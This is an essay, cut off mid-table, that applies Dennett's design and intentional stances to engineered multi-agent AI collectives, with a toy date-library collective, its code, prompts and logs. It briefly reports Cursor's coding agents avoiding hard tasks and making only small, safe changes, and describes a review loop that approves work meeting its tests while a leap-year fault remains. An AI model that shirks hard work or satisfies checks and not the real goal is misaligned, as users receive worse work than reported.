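# Design stance or intentional stance toward engineered multi-agent AI systems

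## What are the two stances, and what is an engineered AI collective?

The design stance and the intentional stance are two ways of predicting and explaining what a system will do. Someone who takes the design stance reasons from how the system is built and what its parts are meant to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and reasons from the beliefs and goals such an agent would have. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the distinction in 1971, using a chess-playing computer as his example. It now also applies to engineered AI collectives, which are groups of AI agents, sometimes hundreds at once, that work together under software people wrote. The people who run such a group can read its code, its instructions and a record of what its members did. They can also describe what the group as a whole is trying to achieve. It is an open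 question whether such descriptions still help predict or explain the group's behavior for someone who has all the information about its design and activity.

### One chess computer, three predictions

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do, such as whether it will capture a knight if that means losing a rook a few moves later.

From the physical stance, the opponent would predict the computer's move by examining the machine's actual state and using the laws of nature to trace electrical energy through its circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle but that nobody should try it. The physical stance is useful mostly when something breaks down. For example, someone who knows nothing about chess or programming can predict that an unplugged computer won't take the knight.

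From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each does its job, so the prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. Suppose the program values a knight at 3 and a rook at 5, looks six moves ahead, and picks the move with the best result. Capturing the knight gains 3 and then loses the rook for 5, a net of −2, so the program will prefer any quiet move that loses nothing. The opponent can do this calculation with whole routines, multipliers, or single transistors as the smallest parts.

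The intentional stance predicts the computer's move without examining its program. An opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and has information about every piece on the board, and so expects it to leave the knight alone because taking it would lose the rook. This is quick, but it rests on a bigger assumption, that the machine not only works as designed but is also designed well. If the program looks only two moves ahead and the rook falls on the fourth, the opponent's prediction is wrong, whereas anyone who reads the program can calculate a gain of 3 and predict the capture.

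In 1971 Dennett argued that people use the intentional stance, despite its greater risk, when no other method is manageable. The best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so a human player's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to play it. He regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

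Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found two versions of the design stance in Dennett's writing. In the weaker version, one assumes only that the parts have functions. In the stronger version, one also assumes that a designer gave them those functions on purpose, which means taking the intentional stance toward the designer. The stronger version comes naturally with AI agents, because much of their design consists of plain English instructions that somebody wrote with an aim in mind. But those aims belong to the engineer, so one can read a prompt as the work of a person who wanted something without having to accept that the resulting group of agents wants anything.

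### How to ascribe beliefs and goals

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the intentional strategy into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

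As a rule of thumb for the second step, one assumes the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. One gives the chess computer beliefs about the position on the board but none about the weather. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the error arose. For desires, one starts with basic ends and adds whatever the system would consider the best means to them. One assumes the system is perfectly rational and revises this downward if its behavior falls short. The second and third steps depend on each other, since what the system wants determines which truths are relevant.

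The intentional strategy's predictions are usually coarse. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the strategy often narrows the options to those few without picking one. Dennett counted this as a strength. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders from the trader's beliefs and goals, but we can be confident that this trader won't buy utilities today without knowing anything about the trader's brain.

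Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs and goals consists in being reliably interpretable as having them. On this view, a system can count as a believer without anyone finding beliefs stored inside it like sentences in the head. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, whatever they "really" have. By 1981 he held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He disliked the label "interpretivism", though, and insisted that whether predicting a given system this way succeeds is an objective fact about that system.

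Dennett also saw that, on this view, everything might count as having beliefs and desires. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent who believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excluded the lectern partly because ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict its behaviour, since we already knew it would stay put. This reasoning is harder to accept for a machine whose owners have the complete plans, because they too might be able to predict its behaviour without ascribing beliefs to it.

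### What an AI collective consists of

An AI collective is several AI agents whose actions affect one another. The agents usually run on language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation. A language model becomes an agent when ordinary software lets it call tools, such as a web search or a file editor, feeds the results back to it as text, and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a similar definition, language models that use tools in a loop and work together, and describes a system with the usual parts.

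When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory outside its working text, because the system cuts off anything past 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The lead agent then creates subagents, each with its own prompt (the written instructions a model receives). The subagents search separately and report back. The lead agent decides whether to request more searches, and when it stops, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

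The prompts are as much a part of the design as the code. In early versions, the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers dealt with this largely by rewriting prompts so that each subagent received an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task.

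The orchestration code is the ordinary software that starts the agents, routes their messages and controls when they stop. It normally also logs the messages, the tool calls and, where the operators keep it, the agents' written reasoning. The log of a single agent's run is its transcript. For the question about goals, a person who has the orchestration code, the prompts and the logs has full access. This does not require access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text.

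In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) usefully divide these parts into what the builders fix in advance, such as who reports to whom, and how information flows during a run. Code and prompts mostly belong to the first group, and logs record the second.

Collectives differ in how centrally they are directed. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits up the work and collects the results. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes a decentralised arrangement with no agent in charge. Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a shared store of code and without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. InfoQ (2026) reported that an agent claimed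 a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Even in this arrangement, people had designed the rules that kept the agents out of each other's way, though they let the agents choose what to do next.

The software company Cursor tried both arrangements. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that its engineers began with agents of equal status, which shared a file and locked tasks much as Carlini's did. Some agents held locks too long or failed to release them. Even when the locking worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. A different locking method helped, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated the roles. Planners created tasks,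 workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this structure, the company ran hundreds of workers on one project, an attempt to build a web browser, which produced over a million lines of code. Lin knew how the system was designed but still described the trouble with the flat arrangement partly in the language of the intentional stance, calling the individual agents, though not the group, "risk-averse".

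### A planner, two workers and a reviewer

A much smaller collective of the same kind will do as a standing example. Its job is to write a software library that reads dates in many formats. It has a planner, two workers and a reviewer, and a controller, which is plain orchestration code, runs them in rounds until the reviewer approves or 20 rounds have passed. The core of the controller might look like this:

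```
notes, approved, n = [], False, 0
while not approved and n < 20:
    n = n + 1
    task_a, task_b = planner(goal, notes, files)
    worker_a(task_a, files)
    worker_b(task_b, files)
    verdict = reviewer(goal, files)
    notes.append(verdict.comments)
    approved = verdict.approved
    log(n, task_a, task_b, verdict)
```

Each of the four names stands for a language model with its own prompt and tools. The reviewer's prompt might read:

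> You are the reviewer. Run every test in the tests folder and read the documentation. Approve if all tests pass and every function has an entry. Otherwise list what is missing. Do not edit any file.

And an entry in the log, after the fourth round:

```
round 4 | reviewer | tests: 46 passed, 2 failed | approved: no
comments: both failures involve dates before 1970
```

Someone taking the design stance can predict what the system will do by reading the code for a minute. The loop makes four agent calls a round, so a run will never make more than 80, and if the reviewer approves in round 6, the planner will not write a seventh plan. The code also shows which agents receive which text. The reviewer's comments go into the notes, which only the planner receives, so a worker will learn of the two failed tests only if the planner passes the complaint on or the worker runs the tests itself.

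Suppose that, between rounds 4 and 5, someone deletes the file that handles time zones. We can predict the response by treating the whole collective as one agent. Its goal ought to be a finished library, and it ought soon to believe that a file is missing, because all four members can read the files. It will therefore put the file back, probably within a round or two. This group-level prediction does not cover which member will notice the loss or which worker will write the replacement.

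A patient reader of the four prompts could reach the same forecast from the agents' individual roles. The tests will fail, the reviewer's job is to reject failing work, the planner's job is to turn complaints into tasks, and so on around the loop. This reader may well say that the reviewer "wants" a clean test run. That is a member-level goal, which is a goal ascribed to a single agent within the collective. One can ascribe such goals to all four agents and still deny that the collective has a group-level goal, which is a goal of its own as one agent.

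### Three claims about group-level goals

People who say that ascribing a goal to the whole collective no longer serves a purpose for someone with full access may mean any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that group-level goals are unnecessary for prediction, because anything they let us predict about the planner, the workers and the reviewer, we could also predict from the code, the prompts and the logs. This can be true even if we can predict the system's behavior well from the goals. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but someone who describes it that way can still predict when the boiler will turn on.

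A stronger complaint is that ascribing goals to the group misleads observers. Suppose the tests for the date library contain no leap years, and the library gets leap years wrong. An observer who thinks the collective wants a correct library will expect it to find and repair the fault. But approval depends only on the tests and the documentation, so someone who has read the reviewer's prompt will expect the loop to stop with the fault in place. The short-sighted chess program raised the same problem. It isn't obvious that the stance is to blame, since an observer who ascribed the goal of getting approval would have predicted this correctly. And a method that sometimes misleads may still be the best one available, as it was for the chess player of 1971.

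The last claim, that the group has no goals at all, is about what exists rather than which description is useful. If a goal must be some state inside the system, successful predictions won't settle whether the group has one. Prediction counts for much more under interpretivism, but even an interpretivist needs an argument to get from "we can do without the goal" to "there is no goal", and Dennett refused to draw that conclusion about human beings. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position for readers in AI safety, proposes replacing the question of whether a system is an agent with the question of how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information we have. The answer can then differ between an outsider who sees only the finished library and the engineer who wrote the loop.

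## Why might full access make group-level goals pointless?

The engineer who wrote the date library's controller knows when the loop will stop, which texts each agent receives and what each prompt asks for. If she has the logs open as well, it is hard to see what she could learn from a colleague who tells her that the collective wants a finished library. The redundancy argument generalizes this doubt. Its conclusion is that full access leaves group-level goals with no predictive or explanatory work. The ideas in it come from older writing about machines and about human groups, and applied to AI collectives they fit together like this:

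1. It is worth ascribing a goal to a collective only if the goal helps us predict or explain something that we could not predict or explain as well without it.
2. Everything a collective does consists of what its members and its orchestration code do, so whoever can predict and explain all of that can predict and explain what the collective does.
3. The code, the prompts and the logs contain enough to predict and explain what the members and the orchestration code do.
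4. Someone who has full access can actually use it for this purpose.
5. So, for someone with full access, it is not worth ascribing goals to the collective.

Put this way, the argument is compatible with the collective having goals and with member-level goals being useful. People mostly predict a language model's response to a prompt by assuming it will try to do what the prompt asks, and under premise 3, the engineer can do the same. The engineer will also need some facts about the collective's surroundings, such as whether a website is down, but so will anyone who predicts from a group-level goal.

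### Thermostats, program listings and a light switch

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, favored ascribing beliefs to machines, even to thermostats. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between when this is legitimate and when it is useful. It is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behavior, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thought that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. If he was right, we can easily ascribe goals to an AI collective under full access, but we gain little from doing so.

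McCarthy also described something close to full access. Suppose we have the complete listing of a program. We can then find out what it will do in any environment by simulating the program and the environment together, and at no point do we need the concept of belief. He nevertheless gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to such a program:

- We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
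- The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the environment to run it.
- We may be able to derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
- They may be the best way to express how one program differs from another.

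McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological, meaning that they concern limits on what we can find out and work out. He suggested that these limits might be the general reason for describing any system at a higher level.

Full access weakens some of these reasons more than others. We can observe most of the date library's current state by reading its files, notes and messages. The designer's intentions are also written there in plain English. The controller has a variable called `goal`, which it passes to the planner and the reviewer, so a colleague who says that the collective wants a finished library is largely repeating the contents of that variable. An engineer who wants to know how two versions of the collective differ can compare their prompts line by line. But full access doesn't speed up a slow simulation or shorten a long listing, and it doesn't by itself provide general statements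 about situations that nobody has simulated.

In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) observed that we can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. On this view, flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. Shoham wrote that this description "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler one. He linked this to a wider pattern in which people give up animistic explanations as they learn more, as children do when they stop thinking that clouds move in order to follow them.

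Shoham also used mental vocabulary, proposing a style of programming in which each component has beliefs, capabilities and commitments. But he wanted engineers to justify such words. They should have a precise theory of what, say, a belief is, show that the component obeys the theory, and show that the theory helps them analyze or design the machine. Someone with enough patience could probably make a light switch meet the first two conditions, but the theory still wouldn't help anyone analyze or design the switch.

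Shoham's explanation of the light switch conflates two facts, that we know how the switch works and that it is simple. The redundancy argument relies mainly on our knowing how the system works. A collective of several hundred agents may be as well documented as a light switch but far more complex, and this matters a good deal for premise 4.

### Does Microsoft intend anything?

McCarthy and Shoham wrote mostly about single machines. The version about groups comes from philosophers who were thinking about firms, committees and courts. Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, reported broad agreement among philosophers and cognitive scientists that attributing mental states to groups is "at best explanatorily superfluous", though he thought it was a mistake to attribute them only to individuals.

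In *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), the philosopher Robert Rupert gave his reasons for doubting that group minds do indispensable explanatory work, though he allowed that they might in the end. Later, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, he asked what the intention explains in the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system." It might explain why the company hired a woman called Sally, but she has an offer letter, an office key and a salary because members of a hiring committee voted for her, people in human resources talked to one another, and somebody sent the letter. These individuals' thoughts and actions, together with the papers and machines they used, account for everything that happened, so an extra intention belonging to Microsoft itself would be gratuitous.

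Rupert's general principle is that we should tentatively conclude that group cognitive states don't exist if nobody can establish that they do distinctive causal and explanatory work and we have no independent reason to believe in them. He thought both conditions held. The sentence about Microsoft may still be true, in the way that it can be true that the average American family has 3.14 members although no family contains 0.14 of a person.

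An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would show that Sally has no beliefs or intentions, since her neurons presumably provide a complete causal explanation of what she does. Rupert credited this objection to Goldstone and Gureckis and gave two replies. First, we have first-person evidence that individuals have mental states of some kind, even if we are often wrong about the details. Second, eliminating psychology in favor of neuroscience means giving up an entire successful kind of explanation, whereas eliminating Microsoft's intention doesn't, because the explanation that replaces it is also psychological. He argued that once we have accepted a kind of state, we shouldn't add further instances of it that aren't needed to explain anything.

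Only the second answer helps much with AI agents, since nobody can offer first-person evidence about what a language model wants. It fits the date library rather well. If we ascribe goals to the planner, the workers and the reviewer because this helps us predict them, we need a further reason to ascribe another goal to the four of them together.

Rupert also discusses an example from foraging research in which a group seems to behave intelligently as a whole. If 80 percent of the food is at one site and 20 percent at another, then under many conditions about 80 percent of the animals will go to the first site and 20 percent to the second. But a single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each, so a hundred of them will produce the efficient distribution by simple aggregation. We can therefore explain the distribution without ascribing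 problem-solving, or anything else, to the flock.

Rupert regarded his conclusion as provisional, and in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019) he was still asking what kind of evidence would support group cognition. His conclusion is also stronger than the redundancy argument's, because he moved from saying that group cognitive states aren't needed to explain anything to saying that they probably don't exist. One can accept the first claim without the second. *Group Agency*, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the best-known defense of the view that group agents are real and that we can't readily reduce facts about them to facts about their members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) disputes the irreducibility, but as its title suggests, someone who rejects irreducibility can still be a realist about group agents. On such a view, the date library's collective might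 really have a goal that the engineer wouldn't need to mention.

### Why the argument looks stronger for AI collectives than for firms

Rupert's explanation of Sally's job offer is complete only in principle, because nobody has a record of what the committee members were thinking when they voted. A historian of the company would have minutes, emails and recollections, and would have to guess the rest. "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" therefore fills a gap in what outsiders and even employees can find out, and it is redundant only in comparison with an explanation that nobody can give.

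The operators of an AI collective have much more of that explanation. The agents affect one another through messages, shared files and other tools, which the orchestration code can log. A language-model agent normally carries from one round to the next only text that the software has saved and fed back to it, whereas a member of a hiring committee brings years of memories and conversations held outside the meeting. Engineers can also change one message, restart the collective from a saved point and see what difference the change makes, which nobody can do with a committee meeting.

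The rules of an engineered collective are also more binding than those of a firm. People in a firm can ignore the organization chart, but the date library's planner can't make the controller skip the reviewer. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), a chapter since revised to cover agents built on language models, Boer and Sileno note that engineers often call components agents even when the components have limited autonomy and a central program directs the whole workflow. The more a collective fits this description, the more of its behavior the central program explains.

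Even full access doesn't make the members transparent, because an agent's written reasoning may leave things out, and observers can have the logs without understanding the weights. But the gaps in what observers know are smaller for these agents than for the people in a firm, which is all the comparison with firms requires.

### Three agents vote

The redundancy argument clearly succeeds for some collectives. Suppose three agents decide whether to accept a proposed change to the date library. Each sees the change but not the other agents' votes, and the orchestration code returns the majority answer:

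```
def decide(change):
    votes = [agent_1(change), agent_2(change), agent_3(change)]
    if votes.count("accept") >= 2:
        return "accept"
    return "reject"
```

In the log, agents 1 and 2 voted to accept and agent 3 voted to reject, so the function returned "accept". A colleague who sees the result says that the group wants the change. That description may not let her predict anything she couldn't already predict from the votes and the function.

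It doesn't help her with the outcome, since anyone who has the votes and the rule can already work that out. Nor does it help her before the vote. Suppose earlier logs show that each agent accepts 80 percent of changes like this one. If the agents' votes are independent of one another, the chance that at least two of them accept is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896,

or about 90 percent. If all three run on the same model and always vote alike, the chance is only 80 percent. To choose between these figures she needs the voting record. "The group wants the change" is no substitute for it.

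The rule also determines what the result would have been if an agent had voted differently. Changing agent 3's vote would have left the result the same, while changing agent 1's or agent 2's would have made it "reject". The colleague could get this right too, but only by consulting the rule.

The colleague might make one prediction that doesn't follow from the rule. She might expect the group to look for another way to get the change in if something blocks it, because things that want something tend to try again. Suppose the function returns "accept", but the software that stores the library refuses the change because of a permissions error. The group won't try again, because the function has finished and nothing in the code will call the agents again. Her prediction would be wrong, and without it, "the group wants the change" means only that at least two agents voted for it.

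Even people who believe in group agents can accept this. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, explains that a group needs attitudes that we can't reduce to its members' attitudes if it is to count as an agent in its own right, and that a group strictly governed by a majority fails this test. He also discusses a well-known example from List and Pettit, in which three members vote on connected questions. Applied to the date library, it looks like this:

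| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the documentation complete? | Are both true, so that we should accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. An observer who treats the group as a rational believer will see that it "believes" both conditions hold and expect it to accept the change, but someone who reads the votes and the rule will correctly predict that it rejects it. List and Pettit think the case is different when a group has a procedure for repairing such contradictions, which raises the question of whether interaction can give a group goals that its members lack.

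The vote is an easy case for the redundancy argument because the agents act once and don't respond to one another, and the code is five lines long. The planner, workers and reviewer do respond to one another. An engineer could still predict from their prompts that they would restore a deleted file, but with hundreds of agents she might have to read for a very long time.

### What if nobody can use the full description?

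The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings raised this problem in *Agents as Intentional Systems*, a section of their survey *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995). They accepted Shoham's conclusion about the light switch, but argued that we may have a complete and accurate account of how a very complex system works and still be unable to use it in practice. For example, even if we had a computer's full technical description, we would hardly use it to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon. They argued that in such cases it may be better to take the intentional stance, as long as the resulting description is consistent and simpler than the alternatives.

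Wooldridge and Jennings thereby deny premise 4. They can grant that the complete description contains the answer and claim only that a person may not be able to extract it in the time available. Large AI collectives, such as Carlini's and Cursor's, support this claim to some extent. Someone who asks whether such a collective will replace a deleted file could spend weeks reading the prompts and logs, or could answer at once by supposing that the collective is trying to finish the program.

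Shoham gave an example in which the people using mental vocabulary had designed the system themselves. Researchers who study networks of processors want to prove that the rules for exchanging messages work. They found themselves reasoning that processor B won't send its next message because B knows that A doesn't yet know that the network is back up. They then gave "knows" an exact meaning. A processor knows something if it is true in every possible state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own current state. So we can replace any sentence about what a processor knows with one about the states of processors. Shoham concluded that the vocabulary was "in principle dispensable" but invaluable in practice, because without it the statements would become complex and researchers would lose their intuitive grip on them.

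How much this matters depends on how we read premise 1. On Moen's reading of Dennett, the intentional stance is justified only if it gives predictive power that no other strategy can provide. If "can" covers an observer with unlimited time, Wooldridge and Jennings have not shown that the stance is justified, because such an observer could read everything. But that standard would also have ruled out the intentional stance toward the chess computer of 1971, whose programmers had full access to its program. It makes more sense to ask whether the stance helps the people who have to make the prediction. By that standard, the practical reply works, and the redundancy argument fails for collectives that are too large to read.

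This reply only partly defends group-level goals. Wooldridge and Jennings themselves say that, roughly, the more we know about a system, the less we need intentional explanations of it. If group-level goals are useful only because people read slowly, better tools for searching logs will make them less useful. And if the reply is right, the design already explains everything that the goal explains, so the goal is at best a convenient summary.

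Group-level goals may not even summarize a system's behavior very well. McCarthy pointed out that a programmer can forget about the transistors in a computer, because the values the program works with completely determine its result. He thought that ascribing goals to a society, by contrast, always gives us a highly incomplete system, whose behavior we can't fully predict at that level even when everything underneath is determinate. The same seems true of the date library. "It wants a correct library" is a fair summary of most of what the collective does, but an observer couldn't use it to predict the leap-year problem.

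Someone who thinks group-level goals would be worth ascribing even with unlimited time to read has to reject a different part of the argument. The natural choice is premise 2, that anyone who can predict and explain what all the parts do can predict and explain what the collective does.

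## Does complete knowledge of the parts leave something unexplained?

Several of Daniel Dennett's arguments concern an observer who knows everything about a system's parts and still fails to understand the system. They bear on premise 2 of the redundancy argument, that explaining all the parts is enough to explain the collective. The earliest, his 1971 argument about a chess computer, is the weakest.

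Even the computer's designers found it too complex to predict from the program, but only because their time was limited. With enough time, they could have worked out its next move from the program without attributing wants to the machine. The example so supports the practical reply that Wooldridge and Jennings later gave, but does not affect premise 2.

### A belief that appears nowhere in the program

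Dennett's *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), reprinted in *Brainstorms* a year later, contains a better chess example. The designer of one chess program complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from the combined effect of calculations about other things.

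A collective could have tendencies like this too. Suppose the date library's agents nearly always finish the documentation before they repair a failing test, although nothing in their code or prompts tells them to. An engineer would be wrong to treat the controller's `goal` variable as a complete list of what the collective pursues.

But full access includes the logs, and if she checks the order of tasks in fifty old runs, she will find the habit. She can then write down "documentation comes first", just as a chess player can say that the program brings its queen out early. Neither sentence mentions a belief or a goal. So the example shows that we can't always infer a system's goals from the text of its design, but it doesn't show that we need those goals to describe what the system does.

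### What perfect predictors could miss

Dennett's *True Believers* answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that human beings are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as particles rather than brokers and bids, and they can predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average without ascribing a belief to anyone. If beliefs are only a predictive aid, people seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

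Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, made by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Similarly, Dennett argued, someone who doesn't realize that various other devices could replace spark plugs hasn't understood what an internal combustion engine is.

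He also imagined a prediction contest. A Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs. Gardner repeat over the phone that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian predicts the same but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

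The contest mostly shows that the Earthling's method is quicker, which is not in dispute. The stockbroker is a better example because it concerns what would have happened if he had moved differently. But the Martians could calculate that too, by working through one variation after another and finding that the market closes at the same level each time. They would then have an enormous list of movements that make no difference, but no idea what the movements have in common. Whether they would be missing anything depends on whether explaining an event takes more than correctly predicting what would happen under every condition. Someone who thinks it doesn't has no reason to accept Dennett's conclusion.

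Much the same is true of the date library. The reviewer could report a missing file in thousands of wordings, and either worker could replace it. If the engineer explains the repair by quoting the log, we learn which wording and which worker were involved this time, but not that the others would also have worked.

### When is a pattern real?

If the Martians are missing a pattern, we need to know what makes a pattern real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) based his answer on data compression. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each. A program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form stripes, and changing some dots at random, more in some pictures than in others.

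Sending a striped picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the stripes and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Identifying one dot among 900 takes 10 bits (since 2¹⁰ = 1,024), so nine exceptions take about 90 bits, and the rule itself is short. More noise reduces the saving. If each dot has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, even the best possible code needs about 730 bits on average. At 50 percent, the stripes are gone and no code beats sending all 900 bits.

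Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than copying it dot by dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist even if nobody is able to notice it, but different people can use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined two gamblers who both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones bets on the simple stripes and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found further order in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each bet.

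Dennett's more elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Nothing is hidden or random, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the next state perfectly. Yet in principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of shapes that move across trillions of cells. Someone who realizes that it plays chess can predict its next configuration by looking for a good move and translating the move into cells, without calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction is risky, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

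The saving in this case is mainly in calculation. The rule fits in one sentence and, together with the starting position, determines every later state exactly. The date library's controller is also short, and someone who has the code could probably compress the logs a good deal. So the compression criterion doesn't favor group-level goals over descriptions of the design. Both may pick out real patterns in the same run. A goal therefore isn't an illusion merely because somebody has a more exact description.

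### Two black boxes

Dennett's most developed story on this subject appears in chapter 14 of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He first told it in 1990, in response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. In the story, a copper wire connects two large black boxes, A and B. Box A has two buttons, alpha and beta, and box B has red, green and amber lights. Whenever scientists press alpha, the red light flashes, and whenever they press beta, the green light flashes. They try this a few billion times, and the amber light never seems to flash. When they cut the wire, pressing the buttons no longer affects box B, so they conclude that some signal in the wire must explain the link between the buttons and the lights.

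They tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through billions of operations until it turns on a light, and nothing mysterious happens on the way. The same string always gives the same color. But if they change even one bit, the amber light nearly always comes on, as it does for random strings. They can't tell which light a new string will produce without running it through the box.

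Box A contains another ordinary computer, of a different make and with a different program. When someone presses a button, the time on a clock determines which of the program's routines run, so the box almost never sends the same string twice. Even so, pressing alpha produces a "red" string and pressing beta a "green" one, with about one exception in a billion.

The scientists can explain every flash, operation by operation, but they still don't know why the alpha button goes with the red light. The strings and the steps inside the boxes differ from one press to the next, so tracing another press explains only that press.

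Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, then explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with true statements about the world and had written software to derive more from them. When someone presses alpha, box A picks a statement that is true according to its database, translates it into English, adds random bits to bring the total to 10,000 and sends the result to box B. When someone presses beta, it does the same with a false statement. Box B translates the sentence into its own programming language and checks it against its own database. It turns on the red light if the sentence is true, the green light if it is false and the amber light if the input isn't a well-formed English sentence.

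With Al and Bo's explanation, anyone can produce a red string by writing "Whales don't fly" in the standard computer code for English letters, or a green one by writing "New York is the capital of Spain" the same way. The explanation also covers small changes to a string, which usually produce amber because box B doesn't accept spelling mistakes.

Dennett made the two programs as different as possible internally so that no simple matching of symbols could explain the lights. The regularity exists because both databases describe the same world. He imagined sending the boxes to Mars, where nobody has heard of English or its computer code. Martian scientists would see the same regularity but would stay baffled until they treated the contents of each box as a description of a world. He concluded that "there is no substitute for the intentional stance."

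Some philosophers in the story object that truth is too abstract to cause anything, so the regularity can't be causal. Others reply that pressing alpha causes the red light to flash as surely as turning a key starts a car. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett gave the more ordinary example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" in English. The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will understand it, and changing its meaning will matter more than changing its color. He held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. If he is right, Rupert's complaint that Microsoft's intention causes nothing needs more support than the observation that letters, votes and conversations account for every step of Sally's hiring.

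### The fable and a collective with public logs

The fable is a serious objection to premise 2, at least if explaining what a collective does includes explaining why it behaves in regular ways. The scientists can explain every operation in each box but not the behavior of the pair. A defender of the premise could fairly answer that the scientists don't fully understand either box until they know what its database is about, but the defender would then be accepting that someone can know every operation in a part without fully understanding it.

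However, the engineer who runs the date library starts with much more than Dennett's scientists, who were looking at compiled programs. Dennett pointed out that compiling removes the comments and other signposts programmers put in source code, and he was willing to add encryption if readers thought the scientists could still decipher the result. The engineer has the source code, and the prompts and messages are in English. When she reads in the log that "both failures involve dates before 1970", she understands it at once as a statement about the tests. A company that publishes its collective's code and logs publishes something like Al and Bo's explanation along with the bits.

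So she is unlikely to be baffled as the scientists were. But the fable does show how much she relies on the meaning of the prompts and messages when she uses her access. If she treated them as mere strings of characters, she would learn very little from full access.

The explanation of the lights also ascribes beliefs to box A and box B separately, not to the pair. Dennett describes each box as an agent only in the minimal sense in which a thermostat is one, with a single, simple goal. In an AI collective, these would be the beliefs and goals of individual members, so Rupert could accept the whole story. Showing that group-level goals are needed would require finding a regularity that descriptions of the individual members also fail to capture.

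### The same goal in different versions

A regularity of this kind may appear when we compare several versions of a collective. Suppose that the engineer builds the date library in three ways and deletes the time-zone file from each, and that each time the file comes back:

| Version | How the file comes back |
|---|---|
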